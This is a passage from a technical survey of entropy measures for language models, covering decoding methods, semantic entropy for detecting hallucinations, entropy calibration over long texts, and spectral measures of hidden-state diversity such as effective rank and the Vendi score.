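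Story writing gives better evidence that p-less does not simply reproduce greedy decoding. For 100 prompts, an automatic judge compared each method's stories with stories from Mistral-7B under plain sampling at τ = 1, correcting for length. It preferred p-less at τ = 1 in 68.9% of cases and greedy decoding in 60.3%. With Llama-2-7B, however, p-less ranked last among the methods at τ = 1, at 55.1% compared with 62.1% for top-p. It ranked first only at τ = 2, at 65.6%.

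Human readers, half of whom co-wrote the paper, also compared p-less stories at τ = 2 with plain ones. They preferred the p-less story in 58.8% of the pairs, excluding ties. Chance could account for that margin, since there were at most 100 pairs and over a quarter of them were tied.

The method took 0.0194 seconds per token, compared with 0.0250 for min-p, because it does not need to sort the vocabulary.

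### Certain at every step, varied over a text

All of these results concern one context at a time. A text has many contexts, and averaging their next-token distributions gives the overall mix of tokens that the model predicts. Srivastava relates the concentration of this mix to the concentration of the separate predictions. For any one token, the variance of its probability across contexts is the mean of its squared probability minus the square of its mean probability. Summing over the vocabulary gives

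C(p̄) = C̄ − V

C(p̄) is the collision probability of the mean distribution, C̄ is the mean of the collision probabilities in the separate contexts, and V is the sum of the variances across contexts.

Take two contexts, with the model certain of "cat" in one and "dog" in the other. Each prediction has a collision probability of 1 and an entropy of 0, so C̄ = 1. Each word's probability is 1 in one context and 0 in the other, a variance of 0.25, so V = 0.5. The mean distribution therefore has a collision probability of 0.5 and an entropy of 1 bit, all of it from the difference between the contexts. (Shannon entropy splits in a similar way. The entropy of the mean distribution is the mean entropy plus the average divergence of the separate predictions from the mean.)

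Srivastava measured these quantities for Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small model from Alibaba, at 200 fixed contexts of 48 tokens from four books. At a temperature of 0.1, C̄ was 0.90 and V was 0.88. The mean collision probability corresponds to an order-2 entropy of 0.14 bits, or about 1.1 effective tokens at a typical step. The mean distribution over all 200 contexts had an order-2 entropy of 5.65 bits, or about 50 effective tokens.

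The next-token distribution can have low entropy at each position even when the text is varied, because the variety comes mostly from contexts that call for different words. After "once upon a", the model is nearly sure of "time", and after "the King of" it may be nearly sure of a different word.

The 5.65 bits depend on the choice of contexts, even though every probability is exact. If the model predicted one token with certainty in each of the 200 contexts, the entropy of the mean distribution could be at most log₂ 200, or 7.64 bits. The collision probability of the mean distribution, about 0.02, also includes the pairing of each context with itself, which accounts for C̄/200, or 0.0045, of the total. This term shrinks as the sample grows, so a larger sample of similar contexts would probably have given a somewhat higher entropy.

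The decomposition also explains why the effect of a decoding setting on one prediction does not determine its effect on a text. Raising the temperature lowers C̄, but it can also lower V by making the predictions in different contexts more alike. The entropy of the mix rises only if C̄ falls by more than V does.

Srivastava shows that when a model generates text, the observed token frequencies stay close to the average of the distributions the tokens were sampled from. Over N tokens, the expected squared distance between the two is at most 1/N. The average is taken over the distributions used at each step of the generated text, after any truncation. The Qwen contexts came from human books, so the 5.65 bits do not describe text that Qwen generates.

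Variety within a text does not imply variety between texts. Greedy decoding normally gives the same answer every time for the same prompt, even when that answer uses a wide vocabulary. The entropy over possible answers is then zero.

### Uncertainty about wording and uncertainty about facts

Next-token entropy does not distinguish uncertainty about wording from uncertainty about facts. Suppose someone asks a model when a treaty was signed. The model might assign probability 0.5 each to "In" and "The" as the first word, with the same year to follow either way. Or it might have already written "The year was" and assign probability 0.5 to each of two years. The entropy is 1 bit in both cases, but only the second involves uncertainty about the year.

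Low entropy does not prove accuracy either, as the earlier drug dose example showed, and it can accompany very poor predictions. Suppose that four answers are actually equally likely, but a model assigns them probabilities of 0.997, 0.001, 0.001 and 0.001. The entropy of its distribution is 0.03 bits, close to complete certainty. The average surprisal of the answer that occurs is 7.5 bits, compared with 2 bits for a model that assigns each answer 0.25. As the three small probabilities approach zero, the entropy also approaches zero, while the average surprisal grows without limit.

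Srivastava saw the same divergence in GPT-2 when training it repeatedly on truncated samples of its own text. The model's predictions on human text became far more confident but far worse. Its effective number of next tokens fell from 26.3 to 2.4, while its perplexity, the exponential of the average surprisal of the actual next words, rose from 50 to 2,189.

Entropy carries some information about errors. Moslonka and colleagues average it over an answer to measure hesitation, and for one model they show that the averages tend to differ between right and wrong answers. They acknowledge that models also give wrong answers with low entropy, which an entropy threshold will miss.

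Shapiro and colleagues tested how much information is lost by averaging over an answer. They ran answers from existing datasets, labelled to mark the false or illogical ones, through Llama-3.1-8B to get its next-token probabilities at each position. They then trained detectors to pick out the bad answers from these probabilities, and scored the detectors from 0 to 1 on a measure that penalises both missed errors and false alarms. The best detector that used only summary statistics for each answer scored 0.43, while a small network that read the top-20 probabilities token by token scored 0.67. The order and position of high- and low-uncertainty tokens evidently matter. But the network still ranked a random bad answer above a random good one only about 72% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

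A detector of this kind can learn which patterns of uncertainty tend to accompany mistakes, but its only inputs are token probabilities. Telling two phrasings of one answer from two different answers requires grouping whole answers by meaning.

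## Entropy of whole answers

A language model gives a probability to every possible answer as well as to every next token. The probability of an answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each conditional on the tokens before it, so the answer's surprisal is the sum of the tokens' surprisals. Averaging over answers gives the chain rule for Shannon entropy:

H(Y_1, …, Y_T) = Σ_t E[ H(Y_t | y_<t) ]

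Here y_<t is the part of the answer before token t, and E averages over all such parts, weighted by their probability under the model. Once an answer has ended, its remaining terms are zero. The rule applies Shannon's third requirement, which concerns two-stage choices, once per token.

Suppose a model starts its answer with "In" with probability 0.9 and "The" with probability 0.1. Only one continuation can follow "In", but 100 equally likely continuations can follow "The". The first token has an entropy of 0.47 bits. The rest of the answer has an entropy of 0 bits after "In" and 6.64 bits after "The", or 0.66 bits on average. The entropy of the whole answer is the sum, 1.13 bits.

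To estimate this total, a program can sample one answer at temperature 1 and add up the next-token entropies at each step. The sum is correct on average but can be noisy. In this example it is 0.47 bits nine times out of ten and 7.11 bits otherwise.

Researchers often report the mean entropy per token instead of the total, which hides how entropy accumulates with length. At a mean of 0.2 bits per token, a 5-token answer has 1 bit of total entropy, equivalent to 2 equally likely answers, and a 50-token answer has 10 bits, equivalent to 1,024.

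### The chain rule for other orders

Rényi entropies of other orders do not add up in this way, but they have a chain rule of their own. Let Z be the sum of p(y)^β over all beginnings y of a given length. Extending each beginning by one token multiplies its term by Σ_v p(v | y)^β, summed over the possible next tokens v. The new Z is therefore the old one times a weighted average of these sums, in which each beginning has a weight proportional to p(y)^β. Taking logarithms and dividing by 1 − β gives

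H_β = Σ_t (1 / (1 − β)) · log E_β[ exp((1 − β) h_β(y_<t)) ]

where h_β is the order-β entropy of the next-token distribution and E_β is the average with the new weights.

In the example, "In" and "The" have probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. At order 2 their weights are 99% and 1%, so the 100 continuations after "The" barely affect the effective number of answers, which is 1.23. At order ½ the weights are 75% and 25%, and the effective number is 16.9. The Shannon effective number is 2.19.

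### Estimating the entropy with particles

No program can sum p(y)^α over every possible answer, but some decoding programs estimate this sum, Z_α, as a by-product. Power sampling draws each answer with probability p(y)^α / Z_α, where α is above 1, which favours answers that are likely as wholes. A program called Power-SMC does this approximately by extending many candidate answers, known as particles, in parallel. Baghaei Potraghloo, Heidari Sorkhehdizaj and colleagues (2026), in *Free Lunch Uncertainty*, showed how to obtain an entropy from its calculations. In simplified form, the procedure is:

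1. Start N particles from the same prompt, with equal weights.
2. For each particle, compute ω = Σ_v p(v)^α from its next-token distribution, and draw token v with probability p(v)^α / ω. This is the same as sampling at a temperature of 1/α.
3. Multiply the particle's weight by ω.
4. When a few particles hold most of the weight, copy the heavy ones, drop light ones and make the weights equal again.
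5. At every step, take the logarithm of the weighted mean of ω, using the weights from before that step. Add up these logarithms to estimate log Z_α, and divide by 1 − α.

A single particle is enough to see why this works. It produces answer y with probability equal to the product of p(v)^α / ω over its steps. Multiplying this probability by the product of the ω's gives p(y)^α, and summing over all possible answers gives Z_α. The average product of the ω's is therefore exactly Z_α, and using more particles reduces the noise in the estimate.

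The estimate of Z_α is correct on average, or too low if the program discards unlikely tokens. Its logarithm is too low on average, and dividing by 1 − α, which is negative, makes the entropy estimate too high on average. Large underestimates are rare; at α = 4, for example, at most 5% of runs underestimate the entropy by more than 1 nat, whatever the number of particles. On 500 mathematics problems, the mean estimate fell from 25.3 nats with 8 particles to 22.6 with 64, as expected if the bias shrinks with more particles.

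The main experiments use a plain mean of ω in step 5 instead of a weighted one. The two versions rank problems almost identically, but the guarantee covers only the weighted version. Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues also compute the same kind of sum at other orders from the same particles. The order-½ result is better understood as a score. It is not the order-½ entropy of the model's answers, because the particles still come from a sampler that favours likely beginnings.

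They use order ½ because it measures search effort. If someone tries to find a token drawn from p by guessing independently from a distribution q, the expected number of guesses is Σ p_i / q_i. This is smallest when q is proportional to √p, and the minimum is the effective number of order ½. For the four tokens "all", "the", "your" and "that", guessing from p itself takes 4 attempts on average, and guessing in proportion to the square roots takes 3.64.

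The experiments tested whether low entropy goes with correct answers in four models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. They used 32 particles, α = 4, and 500 problems from each of two mathematics sets, GSM8K and the harder MATH500. The score is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer ranks as more certain than a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing gives 0.5. The table shows two of the models.

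| Signal | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH500 | Llama-3.1-8B, MATH500 | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, GSM8K | Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum at order ½ | 0.850 | 0.884 | 0.782 | 0.743 |
| Sum at order 1 | 0.821 | 0.866 | 0.779 | 0.733 |
| Sum at order 4 | 0.806 | 0.866 | 0.753 | 0.724 |
| Log probability of the answer | 0.805 | 0.862 | 0.741 | 0.719 |
| Mean token entropy | 0.699 | 0.390 | 0.820 | 0.691 |
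| Length of the answer | 0.678 | 0.852 | 0.479 | 0.626 |

The mean token entropy is the order-1 sum of next-token entropies divided by the answer's length. On MATH500, dividing by length lowers the score by 0.11 to 0.48, depending on the model, and Llama's score falls below chance. On GSM8K, where length is a weak predictor of correctness, the mean scores highest for two of the four models, though its margins over order ½ could be due to chance.

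The sum does well on MATH500 partly because longer answers tend to have larger sums and are more often wrong. When Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues compared only answers of similar length, the order-½ score for Llama fell from 0.884 to 0.741. It still beat log probability, which scored 0.709, and did so in all eight combinations of model and problem set.

Entropy of order 4 adds little information beyond log probability. At any order β above 1, the entropy lies between the min-entropy and β/(β − 1) times the min-entropy, so at order 4 the probability of the most likely token determines the entropy to within a third. At very low orders, such as ¼, the tail of the vocabulary dominates the entropy at each step, and the sum over steps mostly tracks the number of tokens.

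Refusing the 20% of MATH500 problems with the highest order-½ sums raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on the problems it answered from 75.8% to 86.0%. A second use was to run every problem with 8 particles and repeat only the uncertain ones with 64. Over three runs, this matched the accuracy of using 64 throughout with 34.2% fewer particles on average when the best cutoff was chosen for each run afterward, and 27.5% fewer with a single cutoff for all three. Log probability did nearly as well, saving 32.5% with the best cutoff for each run. The signal requires no extra computation only if decoding already uses particles, and the tests covered only mathematics.

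### Grouping answers by meaning

All of these measures treat two phrasings of one answer as two outcomes. Semantic entropy merges answers that mean the same thing and takes the entropy over the meanings. By the chain rule, it equals the entropy of the answers minus the average entropy of the wording once the meaning is fixed.

Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues made the approach widely known in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (2024). They sampled ten answers to each question at temperature 1. A second language model judged whether each answer entailed another, meaning that if the first is true, the second must be too. They grouped two answers together if each entailed the other in the context of the question, so "Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" count as one answer.

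Suppose ten sampled answers to a question about the date of a treaty are all worded differently, but six give 1848, three give 1849 and one gives 1852. If each wording counts as a separate outcome, each has a frequency of 0.1 and the entropy is 3.32 bits. Grouping the answers by date gives frequencies of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, which contribute 0.44, 0.52 and 0.33 bits. The semantic entropy is therefore 1.30 bits, or about 2.5 effective answers. *HalluScan* (2026), a benchmark for detecting false statements, divides the semantic entropy by the maximum for ten samples, 3.32 bits, which here gives 0.39. If all ten answers had given 1848, the semantic entropy would be zero.

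If an answer has a probability of 1%, it will be absent from a set of ten samples about 90% of the time. Small samples also bias the entropy estimate, as the section on finite samples explains. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) uses Bayesian estimation to reduce the computation needed for sampling.

When the model's probabilities are available, Farquhar and colleagues use them instead of counts, but first average each answer's log probability over its tokens. A 5-token answer with a probability of 1/2 and a 50-token answer with a probability of 1/1,024 then both get a value of 0.87. Such values can add up to more than 1, so the method rescales them. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that this step has "little theoretical justification", and simple counts worked about as well.

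Across six models and five sets of questions, semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy without grouping. Asking the model whether its answer was true gave 0.698, and a classifier trained on the model's final hidden state gave 0.687. The models date from 2023, but semantic entropy's score varied little between those with 7 billion and 70 billion parameters.

The grouping can fail. In one case, some answers dated the launch of a television service to 1998 and others to 1 October 1998. The judge put them in separate groups because the year does not entail the day, so the method flagged a model whose answers did not conflict.

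Longer texts need more preparation because two biographies of the same person may mention different facts without contradicting each other. Farquhar and colleagues extracted 150 claims from biographies written by GPT-4, generated questions that each claim would answer, and sampled new answers to those questions. Semantic entropy was again better at identifying false claims than asking the model whether each claim was true.

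### Answers that are consistently wrong

Farquhar and colleagues aimed only at errors that change from one sample to the next, which they call confabulations. They explicitly excluded errors that a model repeats every time, for instance because its training data contained a common misconception. (Readers should check the definition in each paper. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) uses "confabulation" for nearly the opposite, an answer that is wrong under every rephrasing of the question.)

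Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, tested how well detectors find errors that a model repeats. They called an error self-consistent if the model's greedy answer was wrong and 15 answers sampled at a temperature of 0.5 all had the same meaning as the greedy answer. They used four models and two sets of questions, and separated self-consistent errors from the rest. The table gives the range of AUROC over the eight combinations of model and question set.

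| Detector | Self-consistent errors | Other errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.36–0.54 | 0.82–0.92 |
| Token probabilities | 0.46–0.63 | 0.65–0.86 |
| Asking the model if the answer is true | 0.53–0.75 | 0.67–0.85 |
| Classifier on the model's hidden states | 0.75–0.86 | 0.86–0.96 |
| The same, plus hidden states of a second model | 0.81–0.93 | 0.89–0.98 |

The result in the first row follows almost entirely from the definition of semantic entropy. If all the samples agree, semantic entropy is zero, and no correct answer can score lower. The detector therefore cannot do better than chance, apart from differences between batches of samples.

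Among Qwen2.5 models with 3 to 72 billion parameters and Llama models with 1 to 70 billion, larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but the number of self-consistent errors stayed level or rose slightly. Semantic entropy can therefore detect a smaller share of larger models' errors.

Using a second model helps because different models tend to repeat different mistakes. Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same errors on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B made self-consistent errors. But unlike semantic entropy, the classifiers need labelled examples of right and wrong answers.

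The number of errors that count as confident depends on the temperature. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (2025) and *HACK* (2025) both measured confidence with semantic entropy and found more confident errors in Mistral models at a temperature of 0.5 than at 1.

*The Confidence Manifold* (2026) tested semantic entropy on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people often get wrong because of common misconceptions. Mean semantic entropy was 0.115 for wrong answers and 0.060 for correct ones. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.58, compared with 0.77 to 0.92 for classifiers on hidden states. The test used five samples at a temperature of 0.7, so answers had less chance to differ than in the original work, which used ten samples at temperature 1. The questions were also chosen to elicit a kind of error that Farquhar and colleagues had excluded.

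A different problem arises when a model has learned to decline questions it cannot answer, because every sample may then amount to "I don't know", with an entropy near zero. *Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (2026) points out that entropy cannot distinguish these refusals from confident correct answers, so it becomes a less useful warning as models become more honest.

### Entropy over long texts

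*On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (Cao, Valiant and Liang, 2025) compares a model's entropy with its log loss, which measures how well it predicts human writing. Both are averages of the surprisal −log p(y), where p(y) is the model's probability for a text y. The entropy is the average over texts the model writes, and the log loss is the average over texts people write. The model is entropy calibrated if the two are equal.

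A model can be calibrated in this sense without being good. One that gave every token the same probability would be perfectly calibrated, because every text of a given length would have the same surprisal. But a gap between a model's entropy and its log loss on human text is a sign of a fault. GPT-2, for example, had an entropy far below its log loss after it was retrained on its own truncated text.

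Base models, trained only to predict text, err in the other direction. Cao and colleagues measured 19 of them, with 0.4 to 72 billion parameters, on Wikipedia articles, stories and programming solutions. Each model continued 5,000 human-written openings of 128 tokens for up to 1,024 tokens. Log loss on the human continuations stayed level or fell slightly as the text went on, while the entropy of the models' continuations kept rising.

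In samples from Qwen2.5-14B, one excerpt with 0.07 nats per token reads like an encyclopedia entry for an episode of *The Office*, and one with 0.55 is a list of storm names. Excerpts near 2.5 nats per token read mostly like normal prose, and one at 7.6 is a jumble of characters.

### Why entropy drifts upward

A model is trained only on human text, but during generation it continues text it produced itself. One odd token can create a context unlike any in the training data, where the model's next prediction is less certain and another odd token is more likely.

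Cao and colleagues illustrate this with a simple model that stores the frequencies of its training tokens. It generates tokens at those frequencies until it produces one that appeared only once in training. From then on, it draws from a derailed distribution whose entropy is higher by a constant C. If the chance of producing such a token is q at each step, the chance of having derailed after t steps is 1 − (1 − q)^t, or about qt when qt is small. The expected entropy therefore rises by about qtC. If q is 1 in 10,000 and C is 5 bits, it rises by about half a bit over 1,000 tokens.

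More training data lowers q, but how quickly depends on the tail of the data. If the i-th most common token has a probability proportional to 1/i^a, with a above 1 and an unlimited vocabulary, q shrinks in proportion to m^(1/a − 1), where m is the amount of training data. At a = 1.5, ten times as much data cuts q by a factor of 2.2. At a = 1.1, the factor is only 1.2, because a larger sample still includes many new tokens that appear only once.

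The table compares this prediction with the measured relationship between model size and calibration error, the gap between entropy and log loss. The prediction assumes that data grow in proportion to model size. An exponent of zero means that larger models are no better calibrated.

| Text | a | Predicted exponent | Llama 2 and Pythia | Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 0.918 | 0.09 | about 0 | about −0.13 |
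| Stories | 1.114 | −0.10 | about 0 | about −0.13 |
| Code | 1.5 | −0.33 | about −0.2 | about −0.35 |

Cutting the error to a tenth would take 10 billion times as much data with an exponent of −0.10, and about a thousand times as much with an exponent of −0.33.

The measurements are better evidence that improvement is slow for prose than they are for the explanation. They cover only three kinds of text, the Wikipedia value of a lies outside the range where the formula holds, and real models do not derail on every rare word. Cao and colleagues suggest that rare concepts play the same role in real models as rare tokens do in the simple model, but they did not test this directly. They also suspect that newer models do better because of changes in training data, which most developers have not published.

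### What lowering the entropy costs

Lowering the temperature slightly makes entropy match log loss again, and the temperature needed is similar for small and large models. But the lower temperature also raises log loss, because the model gives less probability to the unusual things people write. Cao and colleagues use log loss as their measure of diversity for this reason. Top-k and top-p sampling can make log loss infinite, because a human text that contains even one token they discard gets a probability of zero.

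Instruction tuning, the further training that turns a base model into an assistant, involves the same trade-off. In Llama 2 and Qwen2.5, it lowered entropy and raised log loss, leaving the largest models with too little entropy. In Llama 3, calibration error increased instead, and Cao and colleagues suspect a fault in how the text was split into tokens. Reinforcement learning also tends to lower output entropy, as the section on training describes.

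In theory the trade is avoidable. Instead of changing the temperature at each token, one can raise the probability of each whole text to a power b and rescale, which gives the same power distribution that the particle decoder samples from. Choosing b to minimise log loss cannot make the loss worse, since b = 1 leaves the model unchanged. At the minimum, the derivative of the loss with respect to b is zero:

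E_human[ −log p(y) ] − E_b[ −log p(y) ] = 0

Here E_b averages over texts from the adjusted model. The adjusted surprisal is b times −log p(y) plus a constant for each prompt, so if b is the same for every prompt, the adjusted model's entropy also equals its log loss. The rescaling is hard to compute because it requires a sum over every possible text.

Cao and colleagues prove that an approximation can achieve nearly the same result in a feasible number of steps. It lowers the probability of tokens that tend to lead to high-entropy text, such as an odd word that would derail the model, but reduces the probability of rare, harmless tokens less. The proof assumes that another model can learn to predict the entropy of the text that follows accurately. The version they analyse needs a separate predictor for every combination of position and token, or about 51 million predictors for 1,024 positions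 and a vocabulary of 50,000. They describe it as impractical and did not build it.

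## Entropy of the spectrum of internal representations

Entropy can also measure how many directions a set of hidden states fills. The formulas are the same as for text, with normalised eigenvalues in place of probabilities. The calculation has six steps:

1. Put a set of hidden states into the rows of a matrix.
2. Subtract the mean from each column, or leave it in.
3. Divide each row by its length, or keep the lengths.
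4. Find the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix or the Gram matrix.
5. Divide the eigenvalues by their sum.
6. Compute an entropy of some order from these shares, and take its exponential to get an effective number.

Papers make different choices at most of these steps, so two values with the same name may not be comparable.

### Preparing the vectors

Skean and colleagues compute two entropies that differ only in which vectors form the rows of the matrix. Prompt entropy uses the token vectors of a single prompt, while dataset entropy uses the average token vector from each of many prompts. *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (Li, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) uses the final-layer vector of the last token in each of many inputs, because the model computes its next-token distribution from that vector.

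Prompt entropy can be high when dataset entropy is low, and vice versa. Suppose that two prompts each have one token at (1, 0) and one at (0, 1). Without centring, each prompt has an effective number of 2, but both prompts average to (0.5, 0.5), so the dataset has an effective number of 1. If instead every token of the first prompt is at (1, 0) and every token of the second is at (0, 1), each prompt has an effective number of 1 and the dataset has an effective number of 2.

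Centring can matter just as much. In the earlier example, a shared offset lowered the effective number of the four hidden states from 1.65 to 1.16. Li and colleagues assume centred vectors, while Skean and colleagues' formula uses the raw dot products.

Long vectors also count for more than short ones, because the eigenvalues depend on squared lengths. Without centring, two perpendicular hidden states with lengths of 10 and 1 give eigenvalues of 100 and 1, and an effective number of 1.06. Dividing each hidden state by its length raises the effective number to 2. In real transformers, one token's vector can be so long that it dominates the spectrum, as the section on layers describes. Dividing by length does not remove an offset that all the vectors share, so it raises the effective number for the four shifted hidden states only from 1.16 to 1.25.

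### Four effective numbers from one spectrum

Suppose a matrix of hidden states has singular values of 4, 2 and 1. The eigenvalues of its Gram matrix are the squares of these, 16, 4 and 1, which sum to 21, so their shares of the total are 0.762, 0.190 and 0.048. Four common measures are effective numbers of these shares at different orders. The last column of the table gives their values for a matrix with one singular value of 10 and a hundred of 1.

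| Measure | Formula | Order | 4, 2, 1 | One 10, a hundred 1s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank | number of non-zero eigenvalues | 0 | 3 | 101 |
| Exponential of the Shannon entropy | exp(−Σ p_i log p_i) | 1 | 1.95 | 20.0 |
| Participation ratio | (Σ λ_i)² / Σ λ_i² | 2 | 1.62 | 3.96 |
| Stable rank | Σ λ_i / max λ_i | ∞ | 1.31 | 2.00 |

λ_i is an eigenvalue and p_i is its share of the sum of all eigenvalues. The participation ratio is 1 divided by the sum of the squared shares, and the stable rank is 1 divided by the largest share.

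Rank is awkward to use in practice because rounding errors turn zero singular values into tiny positive numbers. *RankMe* (Garrido, Balestriero and colleagues, 2022) describes a common remedy, which is to treat singular values below a cutoff as zero. The cutoff is the largest singular value times the larger dimension of the matrix times about 10⁻⁷. For a matrix of 25,600 samples, the number used in the paper, the cutoff is 0.26% of the largest singular value.

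The participation ratio can be calculated without computing the eigenvalues. Their sum is the trace of the covariance matrix, and the sum of their squares is the sum of the squares of all its entries. The covariance matrix of the four hidden states has 5 in both diagonal positions and 3 in the other two. Its trace is 10 and its squared entries add up to 68, so the participation ratio is 100/68, or 1.47, the same value calculated from the eigenvalues earlier.

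Arputharaj, Jönsson and Eilertsen (2026) point out in *A Comparative Study of Label-free Representation Quality Metrics in Deep Learning* that stable rank equals the metric called NE Sum when the vectors are centred. Stable rank lies between the square root of the participation ratio and the participation ratio itself, because the sum of squared shares lies between the square of the largest share and the largest share. For the singular values 4, 2 and 1, these limits are 1.27 and 1.62.

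As with probabilities, a higher order gives small eigenvalues less weight. The smallest eigenvalue in this example contributes 14% of the sum Σ p_i^α at order ½, but 0.4% at order 2. The appendix to Skean and colleagues' *Layer by Layer* incorrectly states that smaller eigenvalues contribute more at higher orders.

### Effective rank and RankMe

Effective rank, which Roy and Vetterli defined in 2007, is the exponential of the Shannon entropy of a matrix's singular values, normalised to sum to 1. For singular values of 4, 2 and 1, the normalised values are 0.571, 0.286 and 0.143, and the effective rank is 2.60. The same calculation on the squared singular values, which are the eigenvalues of the Gram matrix, gives 1.95.

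Garrido and colleagues adopted effective rank, under the name RankMe, to judge vision networks without labelled data. Their formula uses singular values, as does Arputharaj and colleagues' version. Li and colleagues also report RankMe, citing Garrido and colleagues, but compute it from the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix. Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2024), in *Does Representation Matter?*, describe the order-1 entropy of eigenvalues as equivalent to RankMe, although the two differ unless all the non-zero singular values are equal.

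For a matrix with one singular value of 10 and a hundred of 1, RankMe is 89 when computed from the singular values and 20 when computed from the eigenvalues. This is because squaring the singular values raises the first direction's share from 9% to 50%.

Effective rank on singular values is never the smaller of the two. The proof uses a link between the two sets of shares. If s_i are the singular values, the effective number of order 2 computed from their shares is

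(Σ s_i)² / Σ s_i²

This is also the effective number of order ½ computed from the eigenvalue shares, because taking the square root of an eigenvalue gives back the singular value. Effective numbers never rise with the order, so

order 1 on singular values ≥ order 2 on singular values = order ½ on eigenvalues ≥ order 1 on eigenvalues

In the example, these values are 2.60, 2.33, 2.33 and 1.95.

Effective rank is at least the exponential of the order-1 matrix entropy, but *Layer by Layer* states the reverse. Its appendix defines effective rank on singular values, so a different definition doesn't explain the disagreement. The proof rescales the singular values and the eigenvalues so that each set sums to 1, then assumes that each eigenvalue is still the square of its singular value. Both can be true only if exactly one singular value is non-zero.

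Whether a network counts as collapsed can depend on the choice of convention. Gowda and Mittal (2026), in *Representations Have Trajectories*, track both stable rank and effective rank during training. They note that stable rank mostly reflects how far one direction dominates, while effective rank can stay high as long as many other directions carry some weight. They therefore count a collapse as complete only if, at the end of training, the stable rank is at most 1.05 and the effective rank is at most 1.5.

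A layer with one singular value of 10 and fifty of 0.316 has a stable rank of 1.05. Gowda and Mittal compute effective rank from singular values, which gives 21, so by their criteria the layer has not collapsed. If effective rank were computed from eigenvalues, it would be 1.46, and the layer would meet both conditions for collapse.

### From dot products to other similarities

The Gram matrix holds the dot product of every pair of vectors. Other measures of similarity can replace the dot product, as long as the resulting matrix has no negative eigenvalues. A function that guarantees this is called a kernel.

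Sanchez Giraldo, Rao and Principe (2012), in *Measures of Entropy from Data Using Infinitely Divisible Kernels*, proposed applying Rényi's formula to such a matrix. They wanted to measure the entropy of a sample without first estimating the probability distribution behind it, which is difficult when the data have many dimensions. If A is the similarity matrix divided by its trace, its matrix-based entropy of order α is

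S_α(A) = (1 / (1 − α)) · log tr(A^α)

The trace of A^α is the sum of the eigenvalues of A, each raised to the power α, so this is the Rényi entropy of the spectrum. Sanchez Giraldo and colleagues prove that it shares several properties with Rényi's original entropy. For example, it equals log n for n samples with no similarity to each other.

In *The Vendi Score*, Friedman and Dieng (2023) measure the diversity of a sample, such as a set of images or texts, with the exponential of the order-1 entropy. The user chooses a kernel that gives every item a similarity of 1 to itself. The entropy is computed from the eigenvalues of the n × n matrix of similarities between items, after dividing the matrix by n. The score is 1 if all n items are identical and n if they are all completely dissimilar.

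When every similarity is either 0 or 1, the non-zero eigenvalues are the frequencies of the different kinds of item. In the treaty example of the previous section, the years 1848, 1849 and 1852 had frequencies of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. If the similarity is 1 for the same year and 0 for different years, these frequencies are also the non-zero eigenvalues, and the Vendi score is 2.45, the exponential of the semantic entropy.

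A kernel can also express partial similarity. If 1848 and 1849 have a similarity of 0.5, the eigenvalues become 0.71, 0.19 and 0.10, and the score falls to 2.20.

Friedman and Dieng argue that the Vendi score also captures variety that average similarity misses. Suppose two objects have a similarity of 1 if they share both shape and colour, 0.5 if they share only one and 0 if they share neither. One set contains a red square, a red circle, a blue square and a blue circle. Another contains two red squares and two blue circles. The average similarity is 0.5 in both sets, but the Vendi score is 2.83 for the first and 2 for the second.

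Sanchez Giraldo and colleagues extend entropy to pairs of variables by multiplying two similarity matrices entry by entry, so that two items remain similar only if they are similar in both respects. In the first set of objects, shape and colour each have an entropy of 1 bit, and their joint entropy, computed from the combined matrix, is 2 bits. In the second set, all three entropies are 1 bit, because colour adds nothing once the shape is known. The sum of the separate entropies minus the joint entropy estimates how much information the variables share, which is 0 bits in the first set and 1 bit in the second.

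*Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) extends the score to other orders, in the same way that Hill numbers extend the exponential of Shannon entropy. The order-2 version is also known as the RKE score, short for Rényi Kernel Entropy. Ospanov and Farnia (2024), in *Do Vendi Scores Converge with Finite Samples?*, give its formula as

RKE = 1 / ‖K/n‖_F²

where K is the similarity matrix and the double bars stand for the square root of the sum of squared entries. This is the participation ratio of the kernel's spectrum. It is also 1 divided by the average squared similarity of two items drawn at random, with the same item allowed twice. For the four different objects, the average squared similarity is 0.375 and the RKE score is 2.67.

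Finding the eigenvalues of an n × n matrix takes time proportional to n³, which in practice limits the order-1 score to about 20,000 samples. RKE can be computed directly from the matrix entries, without finding the eigenvalues. When the kernel is a dot product of d-dimensional vectors, Friedman and Dieng replace the n × n matrix with a d × d matrix that has the same non-zero eigenvalues. The number of samples also affects accuracy, especially at order 1, as the next section explains.

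### Cosine and Gaussian kernels

The cosine kernel is the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths. It depends only on the angle between them, so (1, 1) and (100, 100) have a similarity of 1. Perpendicular vectors have a similarity of 0, and vectors pointing in opposite directions have a similarity of −1.

A Vendi score based on cosine similarity counts a vector and its negative as a single item. Their similarity matrix has 1 on the diagonal and −1 elsewhere, so its normalised eigenvalues are 1 and 0 and the score is 1, the same as for two identical vectors. The score depends only on which lines through the origin the vectors lie on, and a vector and its negative lie on the same line. If one hidden state represents praise and its exact opposite represents blame, the score is the same as for two copies of either state.

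The Gaussian kernel depends on distance instead:

k(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖² / 2σ²)

The bandwidth σ sets how close two vectors must be to count as similar. The similarity is 0.61 at a distance of σ and 0.01 at 3σ. Opposite vectors are therefore dissimilar as long as they are far apart compared with σ.

The four hidden states, (3, 1), (1, 3), (−3, −1) and (−1, −3), have a Vendi score of 1.65 with the cosine kernel. With the Gaussian kernel, the score can be almost anything between 1 and 4, depending on the bandwidth.

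| Bandwidth σ | Vendi score |
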